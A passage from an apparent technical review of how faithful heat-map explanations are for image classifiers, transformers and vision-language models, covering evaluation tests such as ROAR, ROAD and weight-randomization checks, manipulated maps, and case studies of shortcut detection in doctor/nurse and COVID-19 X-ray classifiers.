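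Ahmed and Syfullah measured an average drop of 54% for Grad-CAM and 97% for Grad-CAM++. The Grad-CAM++ maps were tight around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond it. The researchers conclude that the sharper maps are less faithful because the network also uses the rest of the hand. Grad-CAM also did better on deletion, which tends to favour sharp maps. This makes the conclusion more convincing, because the average drop favours larger maps and would be weak support alone. For the leaves, the average drops were 42% for Grad-CAM and 62% for Grad-CAM++.

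### ROAR and ROAD

Deleting pixels, like hiding segments, produces unnatural images that may themselves lower the score. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addresses this with ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Make a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the hottest pixels in each image.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
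4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better map.

The new network is trained on altered images, so they are no longer unusual. On artificial data, when the useless inputs were ranked first, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed and the informative ones began to disappear. The benchmark requires a lot of computation because it trains five networks for each method and each share of pixels removed. Comparing ten methods at five shares would take 250 training runs.

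ROAR also tests a different network from the one we want to explain. Suppose the original classifier recognizes wolves by the snow, and its heat maps correctly highlight the snow. If we remove the snow from every photograph, the new network can learn to recognize the animal's face instead. Its accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful maps get a bad score. The ROAR paper describes an extreme version of this problem, in which several inputs carry the same information and accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. ROAR therefore measures how much of the information about the label a map highlights, rather than whether the original network used that information.

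The shape of the holes can also reveal the label. If a map covers a dog exactly, removing the dog leaves a dog-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognize. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leakage strongly affects the results. Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills each missing pixel with a noisy weighted average of its neighbours, which makes the holes harder to recognize. It then runs the original network without retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

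Smooth maps seem to have an advantage in these tests. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. With integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM was among the best methods, slightly better than the paper's own method. When the researchers smoothed their own maps, the difference disappeared.

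*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) tested this more directly by blurring finished heat maps, or replacing each value with the largest one nearby. Neither operation uses the network, so neither can add information about it, yet both improved the average ROAD score in most comparisons. Part of the improvement may be real, because the values of single pixels are noisy and averaging can make a ranking more reliable. But Grad-CAM maps are smooth because they come from a coarse grid, so it is hard to interpret a comparison with a method that scores single pixels unless we blur both maps to the same degree.

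### Grad-CAM's comparison with occlusion

The original evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful came from a simpler test. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of each photograph, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared a map of those changes with Grad-CAM's map. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

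| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP (an earlier method) | 0.220 |
| Class activation map | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all existing methods. Its correlation of 0.254 was higher than those of the earlier methods in the table, but it is still low. For a single photograph, a correlation of that size would mean that one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Guided backpropagation still reached 0.168, even though it gave nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog". Much of Grad-CAM's agreement may therefore come from both maps highlighting objects rather than empty background.

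The low correlation could partly be the fault of the occlusion maps, which have the same weaknesses as removing segments one at a time.

### Randomizing weights and labels

A map that explains a network should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images, so their maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

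Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the first, because their maps barely changed when all the weights were random. The stripes and ears in a Guided Grad-CAM picture come from guided backpropagation, so they can remain when the network has lost everything it learned. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in a photograph without using a network.

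They also found that visual inspection was unreliable. After several layers had lost their trained weights, the integrated gradients map of a bird still looked like a bird. But the signs of its values had changed almost at random, and its rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero once they took the signs into account.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. By one measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), its maps stayed as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and the smooth, mostly flat areas of enlarged Grad-CAM maps probably raise the score.

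Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by the size of the change. Their first reason is that a method that draws random dots would get the best score. SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, and two unrelated patterns of noise do not vary together. Gradients in networks with ReLUs resemble noise, which helps explain why gradient maps do so well on this test.

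Their second reason is that a faithful map shouldn't change completely if only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it, so the lake should be cold in the maps from both before and after randomization. Strong features also tend to stay important. If one group of features is at least three times as strong as another group of the same size, and random weights give the strong group a positive total, then by their theorem the weak group has at most about a 10% chance of contributing more. In ResNets, connections that skip over a layer also preserve information. After Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of a ResNet-34, its 1,000 class scores still correlated clearly with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

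The two kinds of test also ranked methods differently. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 hottest patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how much the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on this test, although it does much worse than they do on the test that randomizes the network's weights.

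They recommend using randomization only as a pass-or-fail check, which seems right. Their second argument is also weaker when more of the network is random, because fewer learned layers remain to preserve the original pattern. It is therefore a weak defense of a map that hardly changes when every weight is random. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since Grad-CAM passed but still highlighted parts of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network could not use.

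The test result also depends on the choice of photographs. If a photograph contains only a bird against a plain sky, a random network's map may highlight the bird because there is nothing else to highlight. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones, so both passed. Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect what a network has learned in some tasks, even though it failed the original test.

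### Planting the evidence

Another advantage of images in which only one object determines the label is that we know part of what a faithful map should show. A network that labels new images correctly must have used that object, so the map has to highlight at least some of it.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) extends this idea to the parts of an object. It contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species. Because a computer draws the birds, it can redraw one without its beak and leave no grey hole. Every species has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, so removing a part never turns a bird into another valid species. We can then compare the heat on each part with the fall in the class score when that part is missing.

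A network may not use all the evidence planted in the images. If two species differ in both beak and tail, the network may rely only on the beak, and a faithful map would then show no heat on the tail. It is therefore better to measure the effect of removing each part than to assume that all the distinctive parts matter. Taimeskhanov and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting the network instead of the images, though their design can prove only that some heat is wrong and cannot verify the rest.

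Artificial images also have a limit: a method that passes a test on them may still fail on photographs. Each bird in FunnyBirds has five separate parts, while a real wolf's fur, posture and surroundings overlap and vary together. Failure on the simpler birds is still a reason to doubt a method.

### Two identical dogs

Suppose a photograph shows two identical dogs, each of which adds 10 to the "dog" score, and the only other class scores 5. The probability of "dog" is almost exactly 1 with both dogs present, 0.993 with either one removed, and 0.007 with both removed. Covering one dog at a time would suggest that neither matters, although a class activation map correctly gives each dog 10 points.

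Measuring the score instead of the probability would solve the problem in this network, because removing either dog lowers the score by 10. It would not help in a network with max pooling, where the score would stay the same until both dogs were removed.

We can divide the photograph into four equal strips (dog A, dog B, grass and sky) and test two maps, one that ranks both dogs at the top and another that ranks dog A first and dog B last. The table rounds the probabilities to 0 or 1.

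| Order of the strips | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog A, dog B, grass, sky | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Dog A, grass, sky, dog B | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average of all possible orders | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The insertion test cannot distinguish the two maps, because one dog is enough to restore the prediction. The second map scores worse than a random order on the deletion test, although its hottest region is sufficient for the prediction. The leaf maps showed the same pattern, which supports Mandal and colleagues' view that the leaves contain repeated evidence.

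We need a map that highlights both dogs to find out where the score came from or what we would have to remove to change the answer. A map that highlights one dog is enough if we only want to know whether the network could recognize the photograph from a small part of it.

### Manipulated and unstable maps

All these tests assume that nobody has designed the network to produce a misleading map. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) built such networks in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. They trained existing networks further with an extra term in the objective that rewarded misleading heat maps, such as maps with the heat pushed towards a chosen location. The networks lost little accuracy. The same manipulation worked with Grad-CAM on a network trained to resist adversarial images, and the network kept that resistance, so this kind of training does not protect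 against the manipulation.

One objection is that the extra training might have changed what the networks rely on, in which case the new maps could be correct. Heo, Joo and Moon checked this by removing pixels in the order given by the old maps and by the new ones. If the old order still lowers the prediction quickly and the new one doesn't, the network relies on much the same regions as before and the new map is misleading. This is a good use of a deletion-type test because it compares two maps on the same network.

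A simpler manipulation loses no accuracy. In the earlier husky and wolf example, lowering the snow weight by 2 for both classes left every probability unchanged but moved the heat for "wolf" from the snow to the dog's ear. A developer who wanted to hide that a classifier relied on snow could do this by changing a few numbers in its last layer. Subtracting the husky map from the wolf map would expose this change, but might not expose manipulation that retrains the whole network.

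An auditor therefore shouldn't accept a heat map as sufficient evidence of what a network relies on, especially if the developer knew in advance which method the auditor would use. The auditor should also alter the suspected regions and run the network again. Even this test can fail if the developer has trained the network to behave differently on images with grey patches, so the auditor should use several kinds of replacement and keep them secret. The auditor must also test the same network that people will use.

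Small changes to an image can sharply change its map, even when the network stays the same. In *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023) made small changes to a photograph of a "no entry" sign, chosen to disturb its class activation map. With changes of up to 0.07 per pixel (7% of the full range, if pixel values run from 0 to 1), only 3 of the 15 hottest positions on the map stayed in the top 15, compared with 14 for changes of up to 0.002.

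Their method, CORGI, can also prove that a map's 15 hottest cells will stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a given amount. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each cell could take under such changes. If the lowest possible value among the 15 hottest cells is above the highest possible value of every other cell, the top 15 cannot change. For the sign, the guarantee held for pixel changes of up to 0.0009. On average, the guaranteed limits were four to five times smaller than the changes that a known attack needed, so the true limits lie between the two.

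An unstable map can still be faithful. Gu and colleagues used a network with global average pooling, so their maps show exactly how much each cell contributes to the class score. If the hottest cells move, the contributions have moved, even if the label stays the same. The instability then comes from the network, and a method that always gave a steady map would hide it. Either way, one map of one photograph is weak evidence about how the network treats similar photographs.

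### Whether the tests agree

Different tests often rank the same methods differently. Rong and colleagues developed ROAD partly because of these conflicting rankings, and they report that it makes the results more consistent. Rankings still conflict in work from 2026, including the leaf study and Akter and colleagues' three faithfulness tests on brain tumours.

In their 2026 review, Eshghi and colleagues describe evaluation as fragmented. Researchers often measure faithfulness with different procedures, so the reviewers compare figures only where the procedures match or the differences are clearly labelled. For example, two "deletion scores" can come from tests that differ in the network, the replacement pixels and the number of pixels removed at each step.

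*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) introduces Meta-Rank, a benchmark that compares methods across many settings instead of one. This should make it harder for a method to rank high because of a lucky choice of network or dataset. But tests of different properties still aren't interchangeable. A map can rank high because it finds regions that are sufficient for a prediction, yet be the wrong map for checking whether the label would change without the snow.

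## Heat maps for transformers and vision-language models

In a convolutional network, a value's position in the grid roughly shows where in the image the evidence came from. Position is a much weaker guide in a vision transformer, because its first layer can combine information from any two parts of the image.

### Patches and attention

A standard vision transformer (ViT) cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. The grid is the same size as the one from VGG's last convolutional layer. The network turns each of the 196 patches into a list of numbers called a token, and adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. At the end, it computes the class scores from the class token alone.

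In each layer, the network computes three shorter lists from every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token i with the keys of all the tokens, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1:

attention of token i to token j = softmax over j of (query of i · key of j / √d)

where d is the length of each list. Token i then receives the average of all the values, weighted by its attention to them. A skip connection adds this average to what the token already contained, and a small network processes each token separately. Each layer has several sets of attention weights, called heads.

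After a few layers, the token that started as the husky's ear may contain mostly information about the snow. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured the effect of this mixing in a six-layer language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. The class token's attention weights had a rank correlation with these changes of 0.69 in the first layer, about −0.1 in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last.

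### Grad-CAM on tokens

To use Grad-CAM on a ViT, we leave out the class token, arrange the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid and treat each number in a token as the value of one feature map at that position. The map is blank if we use the last layer's output, which is the usual choice. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) points out that the classifier uses only the class token from this output. The gradient is therefore zero at every patch.

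Before the last attention layer, the patches can still affect the class token, but Grad-CAM can misstate their contributions because it uses a single weight per feature map. Suppose the class token gives 90% of its attention to a patch of the dog and 10% to a patch of snow, and both patches have the value 4 for a feature that raises the wolf score. If we treat the attention weights as fixed, the patches contribute 3.6 and 0.4. Grad-CAM averages their gradients, 0.9 and 0.1, to get 0.5, so its map shows 2 for both patches. HiResCAM gives the correct 3.6 and 0.4.

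Chefer and colleagues got their best Grad-CAM results by using the attention weights as feature maps. They took the class token's attention to the patches in the last attention layer, which gives one 14 by 14 grid per head, and weighted each grid by its average gradient.

Some transformers don't need this workaround. Swin computes attention within small windows, merges neighbouring patches between stages, and averages its last grid of features to get the class scores. Grad-CAM therefore works on Swin much as it does on a ResNet.

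### Attention rollout

The simplest heat map for a ViT shows the class token's attention weights in the last layer. It treats each token as if it still stood for its own patch. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout tries to trace the information back through the earlier layers:

1. Average the attention weights over the heads of each layer. The result is a table with one row and one column per token.
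2. Replace the table with 0.5 × attention + 0.5 × identity, where the identity table links each token only to itself. This stands for the skip connection.
3. Multiply the tables of all the layers together.
4. Take the class token's row, leave out its entry for itself, and arrange the rest as a grid.

Suppose a network has two layers and its input image has two patches, dog and snow. In the first layer, the dog token gives all its attention to the snow, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token gives all its attention to the dog token. The last layer's attention puts all the heat on the dog. Rollout gives the dog and the snow 0.25 each, because half of what the dog token contains after the first layer came from the snow.

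In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the blanking test from 0.29 to 0.71. The advantage almost disappeared in another language model, which classified the sentiment of sentences. The correlation there, measured with gradients instead of blanking, was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for plain attention. Abnar and Zuidema warn that the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

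Even if attention were traced perfectly, it would not measure importance, because attention weights depend only on queries and keys, while what a token passes on also depends on its value. If the dog gets 90% of the attention and its value would add 0.1 to the wolf score at full weight, the dog contributes 0.09. If the snow gets 10% and its value would add 5, the snow contributes 0.5, over five times as much. A value can also lower the class score, but attention weights cannot show this because they are never negative.

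Rollout also never uses the class score, so it gives the same map for "wolf", "husky" and "teapot". *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, also describes rollout's maps as noisy and the same for every class. Rollout does include skip connections, although the review attributes these faults partly to ignoring them. The problem is that rollout gives skip connections a fixed share of one half, whatever the network actually does.

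### Relevance propagation

Chefer and colleagues instead start from the class score and work backwards. Their method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the relevance of each output among its inputs:

1. Give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and every other class 0.
2. At each layer, divide an output's relevance among the inputs that supported it, in proportion to input × weight. If three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, they get 75%, 25% and nothing.
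3. Where the network combines two sets of computed values, rescale the relevance so that the total stays the same.
4. For each attention weight, multiply its relevance by the gradient of the class score with respect to it. Set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity table.
5. Multiply the tables of all the layers together and take the class token's row, as in rollout.

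Steps 4 and 5 amount to

table for one layer = identity + average over heads of max(0, gradient × relevance)

map = class token's row of (table 1 × table 2 × … × last table)

The rescaling in step 3 deals with two problems. First, attention multiplies two computed tables, and the basic rule would give each of them the full relevance, doubling the total. Second, large numbers can cancel at a skip connection. If 100 and −99 are added to give 1, the basic rule gives them relevances of 100 and −99. After rescaling, they get about 0.503 and 0.497. This keeps the numbers stable, but the −99 now counts as support for the output, so we can't read the final map as an exact division of the class score.

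Chefer and colleagues tested the method on a ViT with ImageNet photographs. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and averaged the network's accuracy over that range. They also compared the maps with object outlines in 4,276 photographs.

| Method | Accuracy, hottest pixels removed first (lower is better) | Accuracy, coldest removed first (higher is better) | Mean IoU with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
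| Chefer and colleagues' method | 17.0% | 54.2% | 62.0% |
| Attention rollout | 20.1% | 53.1% | 55.4% |
| Attention in the last layer | 24.0% | 45.6% | 46.4% |
| Grad-CAM on attention weights | 34.1% | 41.5% | 40.8% |
| LRP back to the pixels | 41.9% | 43.5% | 32.9% |

The new method did best on all three measures, but rollout came close on the two removal tests even though its maps don't depend on the class. Many ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a map of whatever stands out can do well. In the paper's examples with two objects, only Grad-CAM and the new method gave clearly different maps for the two classes.

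Most of the improvement didn't depend on tracing information through all the layers. Using step 4 on the last attention layer alone gave 18.0% on the first test, which was worse than the full method's 17.0% but still better than rollout.

### Comparing transformers with convolutional networks

The choice of heat map can matter more than the choice of network, according to Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained four networks, each with three random seeds, to recognize defect patterns on silicon wafers. They used rollout for a small ViT and Grad-CAM for a Swin, a DenseNet and a ResNet with added attention modules. In a deletion test that set pixels to zero, rollout scored 0.211 and Grad-CAM scored 0.432 to 0.525 (lower is better). The ViT was the least accurate of the four at classification.

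Jia and colleagues argue that a map is more faithful when it uses the operations that route information through the network. To check whether the networks alone caused the difference, they also applied RISE, which runs a network on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and averages the masks, weighted by the class probability. RISE scored about 0.1 on all four networks. This supports their view that the gap came from the explanation methods, although RISE has an advantage here because its masks also set pixels to zero.

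Resolution may explain part of the gap. The wafer images were only 64 by 64 pixels, so Swin's last grid had 2 by 2 cells, while the ViT had 16 by 16 patches. The ranking also reversed when Jia and colleagues replaced pixels with a blurred copy instead of zeros. They therefore do not claim that rollout is better in general.

*Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) compares Grad-CAM maps from five networks trained to classify lung CT slices as normal, benign or malignant. The data were 1,190 slices from 110 patients, split 60% for training and 20% each for validation and testing. The paper shows maps for ten slices.

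| Network | Test accuracy | Grad-CAM maps in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85% | Broad areas rather than the lesion |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | Scattered heat |
| DenseNet-161 | 88% | Mostly the edge of the image |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 83% | The lesion in some slices but not others |
| ViT | 89% | The lesion in malignant slices, the background in one normal slice |

Panboonyuen concludes in the paper's abstract that Grad-CAM becomes much less faithful on the ViT, but in the results section describes the ViT's maps as the most precise. Both could be true, since a map can mark a lesion that the network didn't use. Panboonyuen defines measures of localization, faithfulness and consistency that might have resolved this, but reports no values for them. The paper also doesn't explain how Grad-CAM was applied to the ViT's tokens, and that choice can determine whether the map is blank.

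The test set had about 238 slices, so the ViT's lead over DenseNet-161 amounts to two or three slices. DenseNet's heat at the edge of the image might indicate a shortcut, as Panboonyuen suggests, but the map alone isn't enough to tell. The study is a reason to check Grad-CAM on each network, but it is very weak evidence about which kind of network Grad-CAM suits.

### Maps for a text prompt

CLIP has no fixed set of classes. It turns an image and a text prompt into two vectors (lists of numbers), scales each vector to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum measures how well the image matches the prompt. A heat map for CLIP shows which parts of the image contribute to this score instead of a class score.

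The prompt now replaces the weights in a classifier's last layer, so different wording gives a different map. In the earlier example with ear and snow feature maps, suppose the prompt "a wolf" gives them weights of 0.5 and 2, and "a wolf with pointed ears" gives them 2 and 0.5. Ignoring the scaling, the first map is (2, 0; 4, 4) and the second is (8, 0; 1, 1). The heat moves from the snow to the ear, although the photograph and the network are the same. Eshghi and colleagues list this sensitivity to prompts among the recurring weaknesses of maps from such models.

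CLIP also scores prompts that don't match the image, such as "a teapot" for a photograph without one, and rescaling the map hides how weak the match is. To interpret a CLIP map, we therefore need the exact prompt and its score, and preferably the scores of some competing prompts.

gScoreCAM adapts Score-CAM to CLIP. It first computes the gradient of the match score and keeps only the few hundred feature maps with the largest gradients. It then applies Score-CAM to these alone, using the match score instead of a class score. This saves most of the runs, but a feature map with a small gradient never gets tested, even if removing it would change the score a lot.

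In other models, image and text tokens exchange information through attention. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, extended their method to these by keeping separate relevance tables within the image, within the text, and between the two. At the start, each token is relevant only to itself, and the tables between image and text contain zeros. For attention within the image or within the text, the update is

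new relevance = old relevance + (weighted attention × old relevance)

where the weighted attention is the attention multiplied by its gradient, with negative values removed, averaged over the heads. This replaces the LRP step of the 2020 method. Attention between text and image fills in the tables that link them. To see which patches supported an answer, we take the row of the token that the classifier used. In an object detector, each detected object has its own row, so we can make a separate map for each box.

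### Maps for a word or an answer

Models that write answers produce one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. The probability of each depends on the image, the question and everything written so far:

P(answer) = P(first word) × P(second word, given the first) × …

A heat map for one word explains only the probability of that word given the words before it. If a model has just written "polar", the word "bear" is almost certain from the language alone, so a map for "bear" may show little that matters in the image. The visual evidence already had its effect when the model chose "polar". We can explain the whole answer by computing the map from the logarithm of the answer's total probability, as Selvaraju and colleagues did for captions, but this mixes the evidence for all the words.

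Token activation maps, a method from 2025, resemble class activation maps for single words. According to *AnswerMap* (2026), they apply the model's output layer to the features at each image position to get a score for the chosen word. These scores don't add up to the word's overall score, as class scores would in a network with global average pooling, because the model computes the word from the features at its latest text position. A high score shows that the features at an image position are associated with the word, but not that the model used them.

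### AnswerMap

*AnswerMap* introduces a method of the same name that needs neither gradients nor attention weights. It cuts the image into horizontal and vertical bands, usually eight of each, and shows the model one band at a time with the question of whether the thing described is present. It records the probability of "yes" relative to "no" without letting the model write an answer. The value of each cell is

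P(yes for its row) × P(yes for its column)

If a wolf is at the top left of a 2 by 2 grid, the rows might score 0.9 and 0.1 and the columns 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying each row score by each column score gives the map (0.72, 0.18; 0.08, 0.02). An 8 by 8 map takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for covering one cell at a time. The method also works on closed models that provide the probabilities of their first word, and the paper demonstrates it on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol.

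The multiplication fails when there are two objects. In a two-by-two grid with one wolf at the top left and another at the bottom right, every row and column contains a wolf, so all four cells get a high value, including the two empty ones.

The paper tests the maps in two ways. In the agreement test, the model points to a described object, and the score is how often the map ranks the cell containing that point above a random cell. The deletion test covers the eight hottest of 64 cells with grey and counts how many previously correct answers change. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, using 800 descriptions for the agreement test and, for the deletion test, the questions it answered correctly from a set of 400 about text in images.

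| Method | Agreement (chance is 0.5) | Answers changed by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.82 | 53% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 0.65 | 49% |
| Token activation map | 0.69 | 33% |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method | 0.66 | 37% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 19% |
| Random map or region | 0.49 | 8% |

Combining 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 grids, which also takes 16 runs, raised agreement to 0.85. Attention did worse than chance because much of it goes to a few tokens unrelated to the question.

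The deletion result is good evidence that the highlighted regions matter. But on the three other models in the paper, AnswerMap beat covering single cells by less than one percentage point (for example, 50.4% against 50.0%), so its main advantage there is speed.

The agreement test is weaker evidence of faithfulness. It compares two ways of asking the model where something is, and neither shows what the model relied on when it answered the original question. Each band is also a new image with most of the context missing. If the model needs both the animal and the snow to answer "wolf", a band that contains only one of them may get a low value.

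The paper's argument that reliance on the image is guaranteed applies to the map but not to the original answer. The wording is the same for every band, so only the image can change where the heat appears, but the answer may still have come from the wording of the question. The paper checked this by covering the whole image to see which answers needed it. The highest value in the map predicted this no better than chance (0.49), so a map can have a strong, well-placed peak even when the model would have given the same answer without the image.

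The maps have practical uses. When Qwen3-VL-4B claimed that an object was present, the highest value in the map separated true claims from false ones with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The paper also reports that giving the model an enlarged crop of the hottest region corrected half of its wrong answers. But only 42 of the 500 answers were wrong, and the crop made some correct answers wrong, so accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.4%.

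### Whether models use the regions they highlight

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated a model's attention map was and whether its answer was correct, in tests of LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL over 3,090 examples. But masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points, so the answers did depend on those patches to some degree.

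*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports similar results on the same three families of models. A classifier using 11 measurements of the attention pattern predicted whether answers were correct with only 52% to 55% accuracy. A more elaborate classifier for a single type of model did better, scoring 0.725 where 0.5 is chance, so attention contains some information about correctness.

Attention maps could be faithful despite these results, because a model can rely on the right region and still misread it. A faithful map would then highlight that region even though the answer is wrong. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases where the attention map highlighted the right region but the text gave the object the wrong attribute.

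Models and tasks vary greatly in how much the output depends on the highlighted region. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tested a model with a dedicated component for finding relevant regions. Masking the regions with the most attention lowered the model's accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. This is much stronger evidence that the model relies on those regions than a sharp-looking map, because the random regions show how much masking alone lowers accuracy.

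Vision-language models may also fail to make full use of the evidence they attend to. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that their deeper layers often concentrate attention on the right evidence even when the answer is wrong. Highlighting that evidence in the input improved the answers without retraining. The attention maps therefore helped locate the evidence, even when they would have been misleading explanations of the original answer.

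## Using heat maps and masks to catch networks relying on the wrong thing

Even a faithful heat map exposes a shortcut only if someone looks at it and recognizes the problem. Researchers have found real shortcuts this way, but in the best-known cases they already had reason to be suspicious, and they used other tests to confirm what the maps suggested. Controlled studies show that shortcuts are much harder to find without such a suspicion.

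### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but classified only 82% of a separate test set correctly. Grad-CAM highlighted people's faces and hairstyles, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

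The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. In their examples, the new maps highlighted a doctor's white coat and stethoscope, and a nurse's short sleeves.

A classifier that used gender alone would label about 86% of the search images correctly, the average of 78% and 93%. If men and women were equally common in both professions, that classifier would be right only half the time. The original network's 82% accuracy therefore suggests that it also used clothing or other clues. The improvement after retraining is good evidence that the imbalance caused some of the errors, although the new images may also have helped because they were more varied. Even without a heat map, the pattern of errors would have suggested that the network was using gender.

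### COVID-19 X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a kind of network that several groups had reported as accurate at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital, and the positive images came from a collection of 408 from scientific papers and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label. On X-rays from other hospitals, the network lost half its predictive performance.

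To find out why, the researchers used Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of just one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm, arrows, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19, P / (1 − P), rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

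These tests are strong because they change the suspected feature and compare the result with equally large changes elsewhere. But each reported figure comes from one or two X-rays, so it shows that the network could react strongly to the letters or the shoulders, but not how often they determined the diagnosis.

Testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from other hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies on it will seem to work in both. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their network's performance came from signs of the disease. Their conclusion is plausible, but they measured only the half of the performance that disappeared at other hospitals and inferred the rest.

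The researchers knew what kind of thing to look for before they made any maps, because the drop in performance had suggested a shortcut and an earlier study had found that networks could use text on X-rays to predict pneumonia.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens without such a clue. They planted one of three signals in the training images for a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

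To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images that lacked the signal and that the network had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the class it was planted in. They treated a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched. For comparison, they used normal networks in which fewer than 10% switched for any signal or class.

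They then made maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image. The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The measure is the similarity index SSIM, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Hands, network uses the tag | Hands, network ignores the tag | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, network ignores the tag |
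|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. But they matched the ideal map almost as well when the network ignored the tag, and for dogs the plain gradient matched it better. Someone who saw a bright tag could easily and wrongly conclude that a normal network was using it.

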